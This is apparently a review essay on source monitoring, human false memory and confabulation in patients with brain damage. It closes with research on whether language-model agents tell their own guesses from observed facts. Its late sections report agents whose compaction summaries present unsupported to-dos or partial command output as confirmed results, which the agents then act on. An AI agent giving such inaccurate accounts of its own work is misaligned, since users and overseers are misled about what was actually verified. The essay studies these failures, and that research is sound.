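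The effect is smaller with real words. Devitt and Foster had people study compound words, including "snowman" and "sandcastle", and then tested them on new compounds. When both halves came from studied words, as in "sandman", the younger adults wrongly called 47% of the compounds "old". But they also called 38% "old" when only one half had been studied, and 32% when the word was entirely new, so much of the 47% reflects a general readiness to answer "old".

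People can catch these errors with a slower check. Someone who recalls that the studied words were "snowman" and "sandcastle" can reject "sandman", even though it feels familiar. Consistent with this, *Study repetition and the rejection of conjunction lures* (2005) found that people who had to answer quickly recognised fewer of the studied words but accepted more of the false combinations. Haste can't only have made them reluctant to answer "old", because that would have lowered both rates.

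### Telling memory from response bias

The framework allows people to weigh features differently and to change their standard of evidence from one occasion to the next. This is realistic, but it makes the framework hard to disprove, because a change in either the weights or the standard could explain almost any error rate after the fact. Researchers therefore need to measure response bias separately from the ability to tell two sources apart.

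Signal detection theory offers one way to do this. Suppose that each word on a test gives a person some amount of evidence for having studied it. Studied words give more evidence on average, but the amounts vary and the two sets overlap. The person answers "old" whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff. If both sets follow bell curves of equal width, two numbers describe the person's performance:

- d′ (d-prime) = z(H) − z(F)
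- c (criterion) = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, the share of old words the person calls old. F is the false alarm rate, the share of new words the person calls old. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. D-prime is the distance between the averages of the two curves, and a value of 0 means the person cannot tell old from new. The criterion is the position of the cutoff, which is negative when the person leans towards "old" and positive when they lean towards "new".

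Reinitz and colleagues repeated their first experiment with 24 other students, but warned them that some test words would combine syllables from different studied words. These students accepted 19% of the false combinations, compared with 33% in the first experiment. The warning seems to have helped them reject false combinations, but they also recognised fewer of the words they had studied, 84% instead of 93%.

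| | Studied words called old | False combinations called old | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 93% | 33% | 1.92 | −0.52 |
| Warning | 84% | 19% | 1.87 | −0.06 |

The values of d′ and the criterion c in the table are approximate because they are calculated from the two group averages. D-prime hardly changed, while the criterion moved almost to neutral. The warning made the students more cautious but no better at telling real words from false combinations, as Reinitz and colleagues also concluded.

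Response bias can also make people seem generally prone to misremembering. Among the younger adults Devitt and Foster tested, those who accepted more theme words in the word-list test also accepted more false compounds, with a correlation of 0.39 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). But people who often answered "old" to unrelated new words in one test also did so in the other. After Devitt and Foster subtracted each person's "old" answers to these new words, the correlation fell to 0.06. Neither error was related to being misled by the account of the film.

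Subtracting one imprecise score from another leaves a less precise one, so this analysis could have missed a weak connection. It could still detect some connections, because the corrected scores for words people had really studied still correlated at 0.37. The simplest conclusion is that these false memories have partly different causes, and that someone prone to one kind isn't necessarily prone to the others.

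### A model of the source judgement

When people can answer "seen", "inferred" or "new", a single d-prime can't show why someone wrongly said "seen". They may have remembered the detail and forgotten its source, or remembered nothing and guessed. In 1990, William Batchelder and David Riefer's *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring* introduced models that separate these possibilities. Ute Bayen, Kevin Murnane and Edgar Erdfelder published a widely used version in 1996.

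A multinomial model describes the judgement as a series of steps, each with its own probability. In a simplified form of the 1996 model, a person who considers a detail they only inferred goes through these steps:

1. They recognise the detail as one they have met before, with probability r.
2. If they recognise it, they recover its source with probability s and correctly answer "inferred".
3. If they recognise it but cannot recover the source, they guess, and the guess is "seen" with probability g.
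4. If they don't recognise the detail, they still call it old with probability b, and then guess "seen" with probability g.

Two of these routes end in the wrong answer "seen", so its total probability is

r(1 − s)g + (1 − r)bg.

Suppose that r is 0.8, s is 0.5 and b is 0.2, and that the person guesses "seen" half the time. The first route has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20 and the second 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02. In 22% of cases, the person therefore says they saw the detail. If the detail is something they would expect to see, such as books in an office, they might guess "seen" 90% of the time instead. The probabilities of the two routes then rise to 0.36 and 0.036, for a total of 39.6%. The error is almost twice as common, although the person's memory is no worse.

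The table adds the answers the same person would give about details they really saw, on the assumption that they remember these equally well.

| Detail and answer | Guesses "seen" 50% of the time | Guesses "seen" 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred, called "seen" | 22% | 39.6% |
| Inferred, called "inferred" | 62% | 44.4% |
| Inferred, called "new" | 16% | 16% |
| Seen, called "seen" | 62% | 79.6% |

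If the person saw half of the details and inferred the other half, both ways of guessing give 62% correct answers overall. If they saw nine out of ten details, the biased guess is clearly better, with 76% correct. These figures illustrate Steyvers and Hemmer's point that a bias towards the expected answer improves accuracy in ordinary surroundings but reduces it where the expected thing is missing.

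The error rate alone cannot show whether a person has poor memory or a strong bias. With neutral guessing, the rate would also reach 39.6% if the chance of recovering the source fell from 0.5 to 0.06. But the person would then correctly identify only 44.4% of the details they had seen, instead of 79.6%. An experiment therefore has to include details people saw, details they inferred and new details. Researchers can then use the frequencies of all the answers to estimate memory and guessing separately. Tanyas's *Modeling Latency Processes in Source Monitoring* extends the 1996 model to response times, in order to estimate how fast each of these processes is.

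The model assumes that recognition either succeeds or fails, whereas signal detection theory allows any degree of evidence. Kinchla argued that all-or-nothing models did not fit the results of ordinary recognition tests. *Measuring Memory Factors in Source Monitoring* defended Batchelder and Riefer's model as a good approximation and replied that source judgements are more complicated than yes-or-no recognition. *Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* later compared the 1996 model with a signal detection model in five experiments that manipulated people's response bias. Both models correctly reflected the changes in their bias parameters, so the choice between them matters less for measuring bias than for deciding whether memory is all-or-nothing or graded.

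### A threshold between imagery and perception

The source monitoring framework mostly concerns memories. In 2023, Nadine Dijkstra and Stephen Fleming asked how people tell imagination from perception in the moment. In principle, people could easily confuse the two, because imagining a pattern and seeing it involve overlapping activity in the brain's visual areas. People might discount the activity caused by imagining because they know they are trying to imagine something. Or they might judge only by the strength of the activity, which is usually weaker for imagery than for sight.

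Dijkstra and Fleming tested these possibilities online with more than 600 people, who imagined striped patterns while looking at visual noise. At the end, a faint real pattern sometimes appeared in the noise, with stripes at the same angle as the imagined ones or a different one. Each person had only one such trial, because people who know that real patterns may appear start looking for them. People were more likely to report a real pattern when it matched what they were imagining. If they had discounted their own imagery, they would have been less likely to report it.

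Dijkstra and Fleming concluded that signals from the eyes and from imagination add together. A person judges a pattern to be real when their combined strength exceeds a threshold. Someone who vividly imagines a pattern can therefore judge it to be real when there is little or nothing on the screen.

A 2025 brain-scanning study by Dijkstra, Fleming and colleagues supports this account. People again looked for faint patterns while imagining matching or different ones. When the fusiform gyrus, a visual region on the underside of the brain, was more active, people were more likely to judge a pattern real, even when nothing was there. Activity in the anterior insula, which is further forward, also rose when people judged a pattern real. The scans can't establish that activity in either region causes the judgement.

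The threshold account is simpler than the source monitoring framework because it involves only one kind of evidence, the strength of the signal. In the framework, people weigh perceptual detail, context and traces of mental effort, so someone who has worked hard to form a very vivid mental picture should be able to recognise that they imagined it. On the threshold account, the picture will seem real if it is strong enough, however much effort went into it.

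Part of this difference may come from timing. A striped pattern in visual noise has almost no context to judge by, and the person must decide while the signal is present. Someone who looks back on an event can consider where it happened and whether it fits with what else they know. People could therefore rely on strength for quick judgements and more on other features when they have time to check. The lopsided errors in Garrison, Bond and colleagues' word-pair experiment fit either account, since a low threshold for "real" and a missing trace of effort would both lead people to mistake their own words for someone else's.

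## What predicts confabulation in patients with brain damage?

The false memories of healthy people mostly concern details, such as a word on a list or the books in an office. After some kinds of brain damage, people can be wrong about where they are, what they did yesterday and what they have to do next. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist who was in hospital after an artery in her brain had burst. She was convinced that she worked there, and she kept leaving her therapy sessions to see patients. A young lawyer with brain inflammation searched desperately for her files because she thought she was due in court. Neither woman changed her mind, even when the psychiatrist found no patients and the lawyer found no judges.

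Both women were confabulating, because they believed what they said and did not mean to deceive anyone. They also had severe memory loss, but many people with equally bad memories do not confabulate. Most of the research tries to explain this difference.

### Who confabulates?

The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described the disorder in the nineteenth century, in malnourished heavy drinkers among others. Korsakoff syndrome is caused by a lack of vitamin B1. Today, according to Schnider, doctors most often report this kind of confabulation after an aneurysm (a weak bulge) ruptures in the anterior communicating artery, near the underside of the frontal lobes. Head injuries and encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, are other common causes. Some people with dementia also confabulate, though *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* reports that this is rarer in Alzheimer's disease than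 in frontotemporal dementia.

In *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015) count more than 20 brain areas where damage has led to confabulation. The location varies less among patients who act on their confabulations. Leaving aside dementia and acute confusion, Schnider found that every reported case of this kind with clearly limited damage involved the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eye sockets, or an area directly connected to it. But only a minority of people with damage there confabulate for long, and nearly all of them eventually recover. A brain scan alone therefore can't predict who will confabulate.

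Most confabulations are plausible. Dalla Barba and La Corte describe a patient, MG, who was waiting for a brain scan and told the radiologist that he had only come to accompany a friend. He said the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and sent him for a scan. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing. In one study they cite, bizarre or impossible stories accounted for less than 5% of confabulations.

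A confabulation can be true. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, mentions that a patient with no access to the facts of their own life could state their age correctly by chance. Researchers usually count false answers, so they would miss such a case.

### Are there different kinds of confabulation?

In 1987, Michael Kopelman divided confabulations into provoked ones, which answer a question or a memory test, and spontaneous ones, which nothing obvious prompts. Many later researchers assumed that spontaneous confabulation was a more severe form of the same disorder. Schnider (2003), in *Spontaneous confabulation and the adaptation of thought to ongoing reality*, describes an attempt to test this by comparing patients whose memory loss was similarly severe. Schnider now distinguishes four types:

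- **Intrusions** are wrong items in a memory test, such as words that were not on the list.
- **Momentary confabulations** are false statements in conversation or in answer to questions. Doctors report this type most often.
- **Behaviourally spontaneous confabulations** are false beliefs that patients act on, at least some of the time. These patients are also disoriented, which means that they are wrong about the date, the place or their situation.
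- **Fantastic confabulations** are stories that could not be true.

Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012), in *Forms of confabulation*, looked for all four forms in 29 patients with severe memory loss. Ten patients acted on their confabulations. Five of these repeatedly tried to leave for work, and one believed he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, even though they visited him regularly. Another patient, a man of 34, told fantastic stories for weeks about being a spy, including one about a helicopter full of armed soldiers landing in his garden.

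The man with the spy stories gave 21 false answers on a questionnaire about his life and general knowledge, more than anyone else, but he had only one intrusion when recalling a word list. Another patient had 20 intrusions but invented nothing when asked about people, places and words that do not exist. Across the group, intrusions correlated only weakly with false answers on the questionnaire (0.22). Only 17 patients took both tests, too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the individual cases show that each problem can occur without the other. A condition that makes one kind of confabulation more likely may therefore have no effect on another, much as Devitt and Foster found for false memories in healthy people.

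### Do patients fail to check what they remember?

Remembering often takes work. Someone who tries to recall last Friday's dinner may work out where they were on Friday, think of a restaurant, and then reject it because it was closed that week. In 1996, Paul Burgess and Tim Shallice proposed that people control remembering through three processes. They specify what they are looking for, check what they recall against the question and their other memories, and reason about the problem when the search stalls. A failure in any of these processes could produce a false memory.

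Morris Moscovitch and colleagues developed a similar theory, the strategic retrieval account. In this theory, a cue can automatically bring a memory to mind, right or wrong. Strategic retrieval is the controlled part of remembering, which includes framing the search and checking the result. Patients who have lost this control accept the first thing that comes to mind.

The theory predicts errors about general knowledge as well as personal memories, because recalling either requires searching and checking. Moscovitch and Melo tested this in 1997 by giving people cue words and asking for a related personal experience or historical event. Confabulating patients gave more false details than others. In 2006, Asaf Gilboa and colleagues had patients retell fairy tales and Bible stories. Again, those who acted on their confabulations made more errors. Confusing the past with the present would not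 easily explain these errors, because the stories don't belong to any particular time in the patient's life.

A person can get a story wrong either by searching memory badly or by failing to check what comes to mind. *Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* (2010) describes a test that requires little searching. Patients judged whether statements were true, including one about Moses taking two animals of each kind onto the Ark. Many healthy people accept this statement even though they know it was Noah, an error called the semantic illusion. The researchers varied how closely the wrong item in a statement was related to the right one.

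Everyone accepted more false statements when the wrong item was closely related to the right one. Patients with and without confabulation both had more trouble with these related items than healthy people did. But only the confabulating patients accepted unusually many statements in which the wrong item was unrelated. This is good evidence of a problem with checking, because the statement supplied an answer and patients only had to reject it.

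### The feeling of rightness

People should be able to reject an unrelated name almost at once, without reasoning about it. Gilboa and colleagues proposed that memories normally come with a feeling of rightness, an intuitive sense that the memory is correct, which arises before any deliberate check and influences whether people make one. If a false memory feels right, the patient has no reason to examine it.

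This would explain why patients are so confident. Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, describe them as producing false memories "with great feelings of rightness". Turner and Coltheart (2010), in *Confabulation and delusion*, propose a related theory in which an unconscious process tags suspicious ideas and conscious processes then check them. In their theory, a patient may be able to check an idea but never do so, because the unconscious process did not tag it.

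These ideas are difficult to test. If the only evidence that a false memory felt right is that the patient insisted on it, the feeling can't explain why the patient insisted. Researchers need a separate measure of the feeling, and the semantic illusion test comes close by showing which false statements patients accept when others reject them.

Evidence on executive functions, the abilities people use to plan, switch between tasks and suppress habits, also counts against explaining confabulation as a general loss of control. Dalla Barba and La Corte cite patients with poor executive functions who don't confabulate, and patients without such impairments who do. In earlier studies, Schnider and colleagues found no difference in executive functions between patients who acted on their confabulations and others with equally severe memory loss.

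Momentary confabulation, by contrast, was associated with difficulty switching between tasks. Nahum and colleagues gave patients the trail making test, in which people first join numbers in order and then alternate between numbers and letters. The extra time patients needed for the alternating part, which measures this difficulty, correlated at 0.86 with the number of false answers on the questionnaire. However, only 19 patients answered the questionnaire, and the man with the spy stories gave the most false answers and was also very slow on the alternating part, so he may account for some of this correlation. The extra time also distinguished the patients who acted on their confabulations from the others, but it added nothing once the researchers accounted for other test results.

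Dalla Barba and La Corte also object that theories of this kind assume a little person in the frontal lobes who already knows which memories are true. But checking a memory doesn't require that knowledge. It can be as simple as comparing a remembered dinner with the restaurant's opening hours. Theorists still have to specify which comparisons the brain makes, and they have only partly done so for the feeling of rightness.

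Johnson, O'Connor and Cantor compared a confabulating patient with patients who had frontal lobe damage but did not confabulate, and found that they were equally bad at judging the source of their memories. This is a problem for the source monitoring framework because it suggests that poor source monitoring is not enough to cause confabulation, though it may contribute to it.

### Do patients mistake old memories for current ones?

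The psychiatrist really had seen patients in the past, and the lawyer had gone to court. Schnider thinks that people who confabulate in this way have lost orbitofrontal reality filtering, which normally lets people recognize that a memory or an idea has no bearing on the present. Without it, an old duty seems current.

The main test uses a long series of pictures, some of which appear more than once. People must say whether they have already seen each picture in the current series. In the first series, they can go by familiarity, because every familiar picture is a repeat. About an hour later, they see the same pictures in a different order, with the same instructions. Now every picture is familiar, and they have to answer "no" to the ones they have seen only in the first series.

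Schnider and colleagues calculate a score for temporal context confusion:

TCC = F₂/H₂ − F₁/H₁

H is the number of repeats the person correctly recognises, and F is the number of pictures the person wrongly calls repeats. The small numbers stand for the first and second series. If a patient recognises 30 repeats in each series and makes 3 false claims in the first and 18 in the second, the score is 18/30 − 3/30 = 0.5. Subtracting the first series' result helps separate this confusion from generally poor memory for pictures. In earlier studies, healthy people and patients who did not confabulate scored below 0.3.

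Nahum and colleagues also measured how well patients learned that an expected result no longer followed, which is called extinction. Many animals can do this. Patients saw two faces and predicted which one would have a black disk on its nose. After several correct choices, the disk moved to the other face. Patients who noticed that the disk was missing should have chosen the other face next time.

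The table compares the average scores of the ten patients who acted on their confabulations with those of the others.

| | Acted on their confabulations | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal context confusion | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Chose the same face after the disk had gone | 74% | 24% |
| Questions about time, place and situation answered correctly, out of 20 | 9.3 | 16.6 |

A formula that used patients' errors on the face test and their delayed recall of a word list classified 93% of them correctly. It would probably be less accurate for new patients, because Nahum and colleagues developed it on the same people. Patients also had to be disoriented to receive the diagnosis, and both tests correlate strongly with disorientation, so some of the difference between the groups results from how the researchers chose them.

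Other evidence supports the theory. When healthy people do the second series of pictures, they use the orbitofrontal area that is usually damaged in these patients. As patients recover, their picture scores improve and they stop confabulating. Electrical recordings also show a distinctive response in healthy people 200 to 300 milliseconds after they see a picture familiar only from the earlier series. Signs of recognition appear later, at about 400 to 600 milliseconds, so Schnider concludes that the brain filters a memory before the person knows exactly what it is.

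Dalla Barba and La Corte doubt that anyone could verify a memory such as "Last night I had dinner at the restaurant" so quickly. But Schnider claims only that the filter marks whether the memory concerns the present, not that it verifies the content. Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the experiments cover minutes or an hour, while patients confabulate about jobs they left years ago, and the same process may not be responsible for both.

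The picture test predicted confabulation less well in some studies of patients who had the same disease but whose memory loss varied in severity. Response bias can also hide the confusion that the test is meant to detect. One of Schnider's patients was so wary of the second series that he denied having seen any of the pictures before. He showed the usual confusion only after the researchers told him that correct recognitions would count as well as correct rejections.

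Schnider does not apply the theory to every confabulation. Only a fairly small share of patients who give false answers in conversation have this kind of confusion, so the other patients' answers need a different explanation.

### Do patients mistake habits for single events?

Patients who confabulate often describe their habits when asked about a particular day. A patient who spent yesterday in hospital may say that they went to work and had dinner at home "as usual". Gianfranco Dalla Barba proposes that these patients confuse what they have done repeatedly with what happened once.

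Dalla Barba uses the term "temporal consciousness" for the ability that goes wrong in confabulation. People use it to remember their own past, know their present situation and imagine their own future. Confabulation can affect all three. A 67-year-old woman said that her illness had begun with a sore throat, that she couldn't go to school and that her mother had called the doctor. Another patient tried to leave his hospital room because he believed a taxi was waiting to take him shopping. Such patients can usually still answer questions about public events, including likely future ones.

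Serra and colleagues tested the theory with a recognition task in which people studied some items once and others four times. The confabulating patients tended to treat the repeated items as if they had seen them only once. Patients with memory loss who did not confabulate did not make this mistake. This result is the most direct evidence for the theory, and it comes from a task unrelated to the patients' own habits.

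The theory explains MG's story about his friend less well, because there is no evidence that he often took friends to hospital. Dalla Barba and La Corte suggest that when no habit fits, patients infer the most plausible explanation for their situation. That may be right, but it adds a second process and makes the theory harder to disprove. The theory also attributes confabulations about the past and the future to a single failure, which is hard to reconcile with a patient Schnider and colleagues reported in 2013 who confabulated only about the future.

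The two groups also disagree about the hippocampus, a brain region essential for forming new memories. Dalla Barba and La Corte argue that patients need at least part of it to confabulate, and that people who have lost it completely on both sides cannot remember but do not confabulate. They cite a review of 79 confabulating patients, none of whom had hippocampal damage. Schnider replies that some patients with extensive hippocampal damage do confabulate. Dalla Barba and La Corte answer that the damage in those cases was not complete, so the dispute depends on very few patients.

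Despite these disputes, the temporal theory and reality filtering both hold that the patient retrieves something based on real experience and applies it to the wrong occasion. Schnider considers the two theories compatible, but thinks reality filtering explains only some confabulations.

### Do patients invent answers to fill a gap?

The oldest explanation is that patients make things up to hide that they can't remember. In 1901, Karl Bonhoeffer described patients who confabulated out of embarrassment. If this were the main cause, patients should be most likely to confabulate about things they certainly can't remember.

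Researchers have asked questions that almost nobody can answer, such as "What did you do on March 13, 1985?" Healthy people say that they don't know, and Dalla Barba and La Corte report that confabulating patients usually say the same. Nahum and colleagues found invented answers to such questions so rare that they did not analyse them separately. The patients were free to say they didn't know, unlike healthy people in experiments that force them to answer. One exception is a patient, described by Dalla Barba and Decaix in 2009, who confabulated answers to questions like the one about March 1985.

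Nahum and colleagues also asked 25 patients 15 questions about things that do not exist, including a "princess Lolita", a town called Bleumont and the word "watercove". Twenty of the patients invented no answers, and the average was 0.6 invented answers per patient. A gap in memory is therefore not enough to make most patients confabulate.

Nahum and colleagues still think that gap-filling explains some momentary confabulations, because patients who invented more answers to these questions also gave more false answers on the other questionnaire. The correlation was 0.69 among the 15 patients who answered both, but it depends heavily on the man with the spy stories, who had the highest score on each. Without him, the correlation calculated from the patients' published scores is only about 0.30, which could easily be chance in so small a group. *Confabulations (II)*, a review of the theories,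 calls gap-filling models outdated, and these results give little reason to revive them as a general explanation.

Patients often confabulate about yesterday but admit that they can't remember a day in 1985, perhaps because "yesterday" brings a familiar routine to mind, while a random date brings up nothing in particular. If so, confabulation would require a plausible substitute as well as a gap in memory. The questions about invented things count somewhat against this idea. "Bleumont" sounds like a town in France and "watercove" suggests a sheltered bay, but most patients did not use these associations to make up an answer.

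### Do patients confabulate what they wish were true?

Some confabulations describe a more pleasant life than the patient really has. In 2007, Aikaterini Fotopoulou, Martin Conway and Mark Solms argued that motives influence which memories patients take to be real. A patient who has lost a career may accept a memory of being at work because it is more pleasant than the truth. Fotopoulou and colleagues later found that confabulations tended to be positive, and Alkathiri and colleagues reported a similar bias in what confabulating patients falsely recalled and recognised.

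Some patients' confabulations are unpleasant, however. Wishful thinking does not easily explain the man who planned a funeral for his living wife and daughter. Other patients believe they have business meetings or family duties, which are neither especially pleasant nor unpleasant.

Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016) tested whether pleasant material affects the filter in *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*. They gave 19 healthy people a version of Schnider's picture test with 120 neutral and 120 pleasant photographs, and recorded their brains' electrical activity. On each picture's first appearance in the second series, people correctly said "not yet seen" for 96.2% of the pleasant pictures and 96.7% of the neutral ones. Both kinds of picture produced the electrical response that Schnider associates with filtering, with no clear difference in size.

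This is evidence against the idea that pleasant material gets past the filter more easily, but a weak test of Fotopoulou's theory. The volunteers had healthy brains and made almost no errors, so a difference would have been hard to detect. A pleasant photograph of a landscape also has nothing to do with what someone wishes about their own life. A better test would give patients pictures or statements about things they personally want to be true.

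Schnider suggests that the evidence can be reconciled if motives influence what patients confabulate about, and perhaps how readily they talk about it, but don't cause the underlying failure. For example, damage to the filter might make a patient unable to tell old plans from current ones, and the patient's wishes might then favour one old plan over another. Liverani and colleagues also leave this possibility open. It would explain why many confabulations are pleasant, but a strong wish might still lower the standard of evidence in some patients.

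### Which predictors could researchers test in agents?

The table lists the main predictors as conditions a researcher could vary in an AI agent. The ratings apply only to the evidence from people.

| Condition to vary | Support in people |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent checks a retrieved answer before accepting it | Moderate. Confabulating patients accept unrelated false statements that other patients reject, but the feeling of rightness is hard to measure. |
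| How closely a false answer resembles the true one | Good for people in general. It does not distinguish confabulating patients from others. |
| How much familiar but outdated material from earlier tasks is present | Strong for patients who act on their confabulations, when researchers compare people with similar memory loss. Weaker in some other groups. |
| Whether the agent must give up an expectation after a result contradicts it | Strong for the same patients, but the studies are small and come mainly from one laboratory. |
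| Whether a question concerns an exception to a routine | Moderate. Many case reports and one recognition experiment support it. |
| How often the agent must switch between tasks or rules | Mixed. Poor switching goes with false answers to questions. Studies disagree on whether it also goes with acting on confabulations. |
| Whether information is missing, with nothing else changed | Weak. Most patients say that they don't know. |
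| Whether a plausible substitute for the missing information is available | Uncertain. It could explain why patients confabulate about yesterday but not about a random date. |
| How desirable the false answer is | Mixed. It may influence the content more than the chance of confabulating. |

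## Can language models tell their own text from what they were given?

Like human memories, the names a language model learned in training aren't labelled with their source. The weights don't normally show which document a name came from, or whether it came from any document. But markers in the context window usually show whether text came from the user, a tool or the model, so a model that used them well could avoid many of the mistakes people make.

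### How a guess becomes a fact

Suppose an agent has to change a project's time limit and writes, without looking in the folder, that the settings are in config/settings.json. The path comes from the model's weights, because many projects keep their settings there. The sentence stays in the context window, and thirty steps later the agent copies the path into instructions for other programmers. By then the path is part of the text the model is continuing, just as a path from a real folder listing would be.

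The markers show that the model wrote the sentence, but not whether it was guessing, because accurate accounts of what its tools returned have the same marker. To tell a guess from an observation, the agent has to look back for a tool result that supports the sentence.

In a long session, the tool result may no longer be in the model's context. When the text outgrows the context window, many agent programs have a model summarise the earlier steps and then remove the originals, a process programmers call compaction. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 of the prompts used to produce these summaries and found that 21 require decisions or next steps as well as a record of what happened. The summary therefore mixes facts with the model's own plans without separating them.

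Min and Chen had an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna attempt 90 tasks in simulated apps, three times each. Another model then judged whether the tool results or the previous summary supported each entry in the agent's summaries. It found no support for 67.7% of the open to-dos, but only 3.4% of the exact identifiers. Min and Chen did not count the user's request as a source, so a to-do that correctly repeated the request would count as unsupported, and the 67.7% is therefore not a rate of invention.

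Some of these entries did cause failures. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs to the action that went wrong, and in 29 the agent was carrying out an entry in its summary. No tool result supported 22 of those entries, and a tool result contradicted another three. In one task, the user wanted to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary reduced this to sending the friend the list of films, so the agent sent every title in a note, including those the friend had not asked for.

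When Min and Chen deleted unsupported entries from the summaries, agents solved more tasks reliably with both models and on both task sets tested. This is better evidence that the entries cause failures than tracing only the failures, which can't show how often agents follow such entries without harm.

The model mostly wrote new unsupported decisions and to-dos in each summary. Every summary contained about four, but only 20.5% reappeared in the next one. This complicates the idea that a single guess gradually comes to be treated as fact.

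Summaries can also corrupt facts that the agent had established. *Slipstream* (2026) describes a search in which the summary replaced a confirmed name, Tom Thumb, with an invented one. The agent then searched for the invented name and never recovered. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents a subtler error in Claude Code. When a command ran too long and the system stopped it, the summary recorded its real but partial output as a confirmed result and left out that the command never finished. The agent accepted this in later sessions without checking.

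Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but Young, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, points out that programs often delete it once the user sends another message. According to documentation Young quotes, newer Claude models keep it by default. An agent that keeps its conclusion without the reasoning loses something like the traces of mental effort that help people recognise their own thoughts. Researchers could test whether this matters by deleting the reasoning in half of an agent's sessions and comparing how often the agent later treats its own conclusions as observations in each half.

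### Word pairs for language models

Ranjan and colleagues ran the closest equivalent to the human experiments, using related word pairs taken from false-memory lists like the one for "needle". They tested six open models: four versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion weights, and two of Meta's Llama models. The models copied the second word of some pairs and made up the second word of others. They then had to say whether each second word was external (supplied) or internal (their own), and rate their confidence from 1 to 6.

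The markers alone don't show whether the model was given the second word or came up with it, because the model writes the word in its reply in both cases. It has to check whether the word also appears in the message it received.

In the first experiment, the question came immediately after each pair. All six models identified 100% of their own words, but their results on supplied words varied. Llama 3.3 70B got 94.4% of the supplied words right when it did everything in one reply and 100% when the steps were in separate turns. The smallest Gemma got 47.9% right in separate turns. It called more than half of the supplied words its own, so its perfect score on its own words may reflect a tendency to give that answer.

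Models also failed to copy some supplied words, which Ranjan and colleagues call reading hallucinations. The smallest Gemma failed to copy 63.2% of them when it did the whole task in one reply. These copying errors were the strongest predictor of a wrong source judgement. But the scoring counts it as a mistake when a model replaces a supplied word with another and then answers "internal", which is arguably right because the model did make up the word it wrote.

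Copying errors don't explain all of the wrong judgements. With separate turns, the smallest Gemma copied far more words correctly, but it judged the source of those words correctly only 53.5% of the time, little better than guessing.

### What happened after a delay

In the second experiment, each model worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering questions about where the words came from. Without feedback, the models correctly identified 76.3% of the supplied words but only 38.5% of their own. They attributed most of their own words to the user, which resembles people's externalising errors.

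Signal detection theory can separate the models' ability to tell the sources apart (d′) from their leaning towards one answer (c). Let H be the share of their own words that the models called internal, 0.385. F is the share of supplied words they called internal, which is 1 − 0.763, or 0.237. The formulas then give:

- d′ = z(0.385) − z(0.237) = −0.293 + 0.717 ≈ 0.42
- c = −½ [z(0.385) + z(0.237)] = −½ (−0.293 − 0.717) ≈ 0.51

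The positive c means the models were biased towards answering "external". Removing this bias would not have helped much, because a model with a d′ of 0.42 and no bias would be right about 58% of the time on each kind of word, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Even 0.42 overstates what most of the models could do. When Ranjan and colleagues calculated d′ separately for each run, most models averaged close to zero. Llama 3.3 was the clear exception, with 2.01 after 10 pairs and 1.62 after 20. One of the larger Gemma models gave the same answer for all of its own words within each run, calling them external in 376 of 400 runs and internal in the other 24, so its answers didn't depend on the individual word.

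The models' errors therefore resemble human externalising errors less than the percentages suggest. People in the human experiments could usually tell the sources apart, and their mistakes were biased in one direction. Most of these models showed a bias but couldn't tell the sources apart. The direction of their bias also changed, since they had mostly favoured "internal" when asked immediately.

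### Feedback, confidence and related words

In half of the runs, Ranjan and colleagues told the models after each answer whether it was right. The table shows the results after a delay, averaged over all six models. The values of d′ and c are calculated from these averages.

| | Supplied words identified | Own words identified | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 0.42 | 0.51 |
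| Feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 0.33 | 0.00 |

Feedback removed the bias but did not make the models as a group better at telling the sources apart. The warning in Reinitz and colleagues' experiment on false word combinations had much the same effect on students. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that feedback did more than shift the models' bias, which is true of some models. After 10 pairs, Llama 3.3's d′ rose to 2.28, while the smallest Gemma's fell to −0.95. A d′ well below zero means a model can partly tell the sources apart but labels them the wrong way round.

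Feedback also raised the odds of a model miscopying a supplied word by a factor of 3.7. An agent that receives constant corrections could therefore become less accurate about what it has read.

The models' confidence was almost useless for judging whether they were right. After a delay, average confidence in right and wrong answers differed by only 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Confidence depended far more on which model was answering than on whether the answer was right. In the human word-pair study from which Ranjan and colleagues took their materials, people were also equally sure of right and wrong answers for imagined words.

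Related words lead people to remember words that were not on the list. In the immediate test, however, models copied a supplied word slightly more accurately when it was closely related to the first word, probably because they would have predicted it anyway. Since this effect is the opposite of the one in people, relatedness fails the test for a measurable analogue in this experiment.

The contrast needs a fairer test, though, because the human error concerns a word that nobody supplied, whereas the models were copying a word in front of them. An agent that expects a certain file in a folder might copy its name correctly when it is there and still invent the file when it isn't. The effect was also small, and Ranjan and colleagues did not deliberately vary how related the words were.

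These results may not apply to current agents. The models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and none of the words came from a tool. Ranjan and colleagues had each model always choose its most probable next token, while agents often run with some randomness. They also left the context window at the software's default length. If that was too short for the longer conversations, the earliest pairs would have dropped out, and the models could not have judged their source.

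### Do newer models notice text they did not write?

Developers can write the beginning of a model's reply, or insert a whole earlier reply that the model never produced. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this to test newer models. They started with 1,527 harmless choices, such as indie games or blockbuster games, and kept those on which a model gave the same answer across seven wordings. They then inserted a passage arguing for the other option into the model's turn and asked the model whether it had written all of its earlier text.

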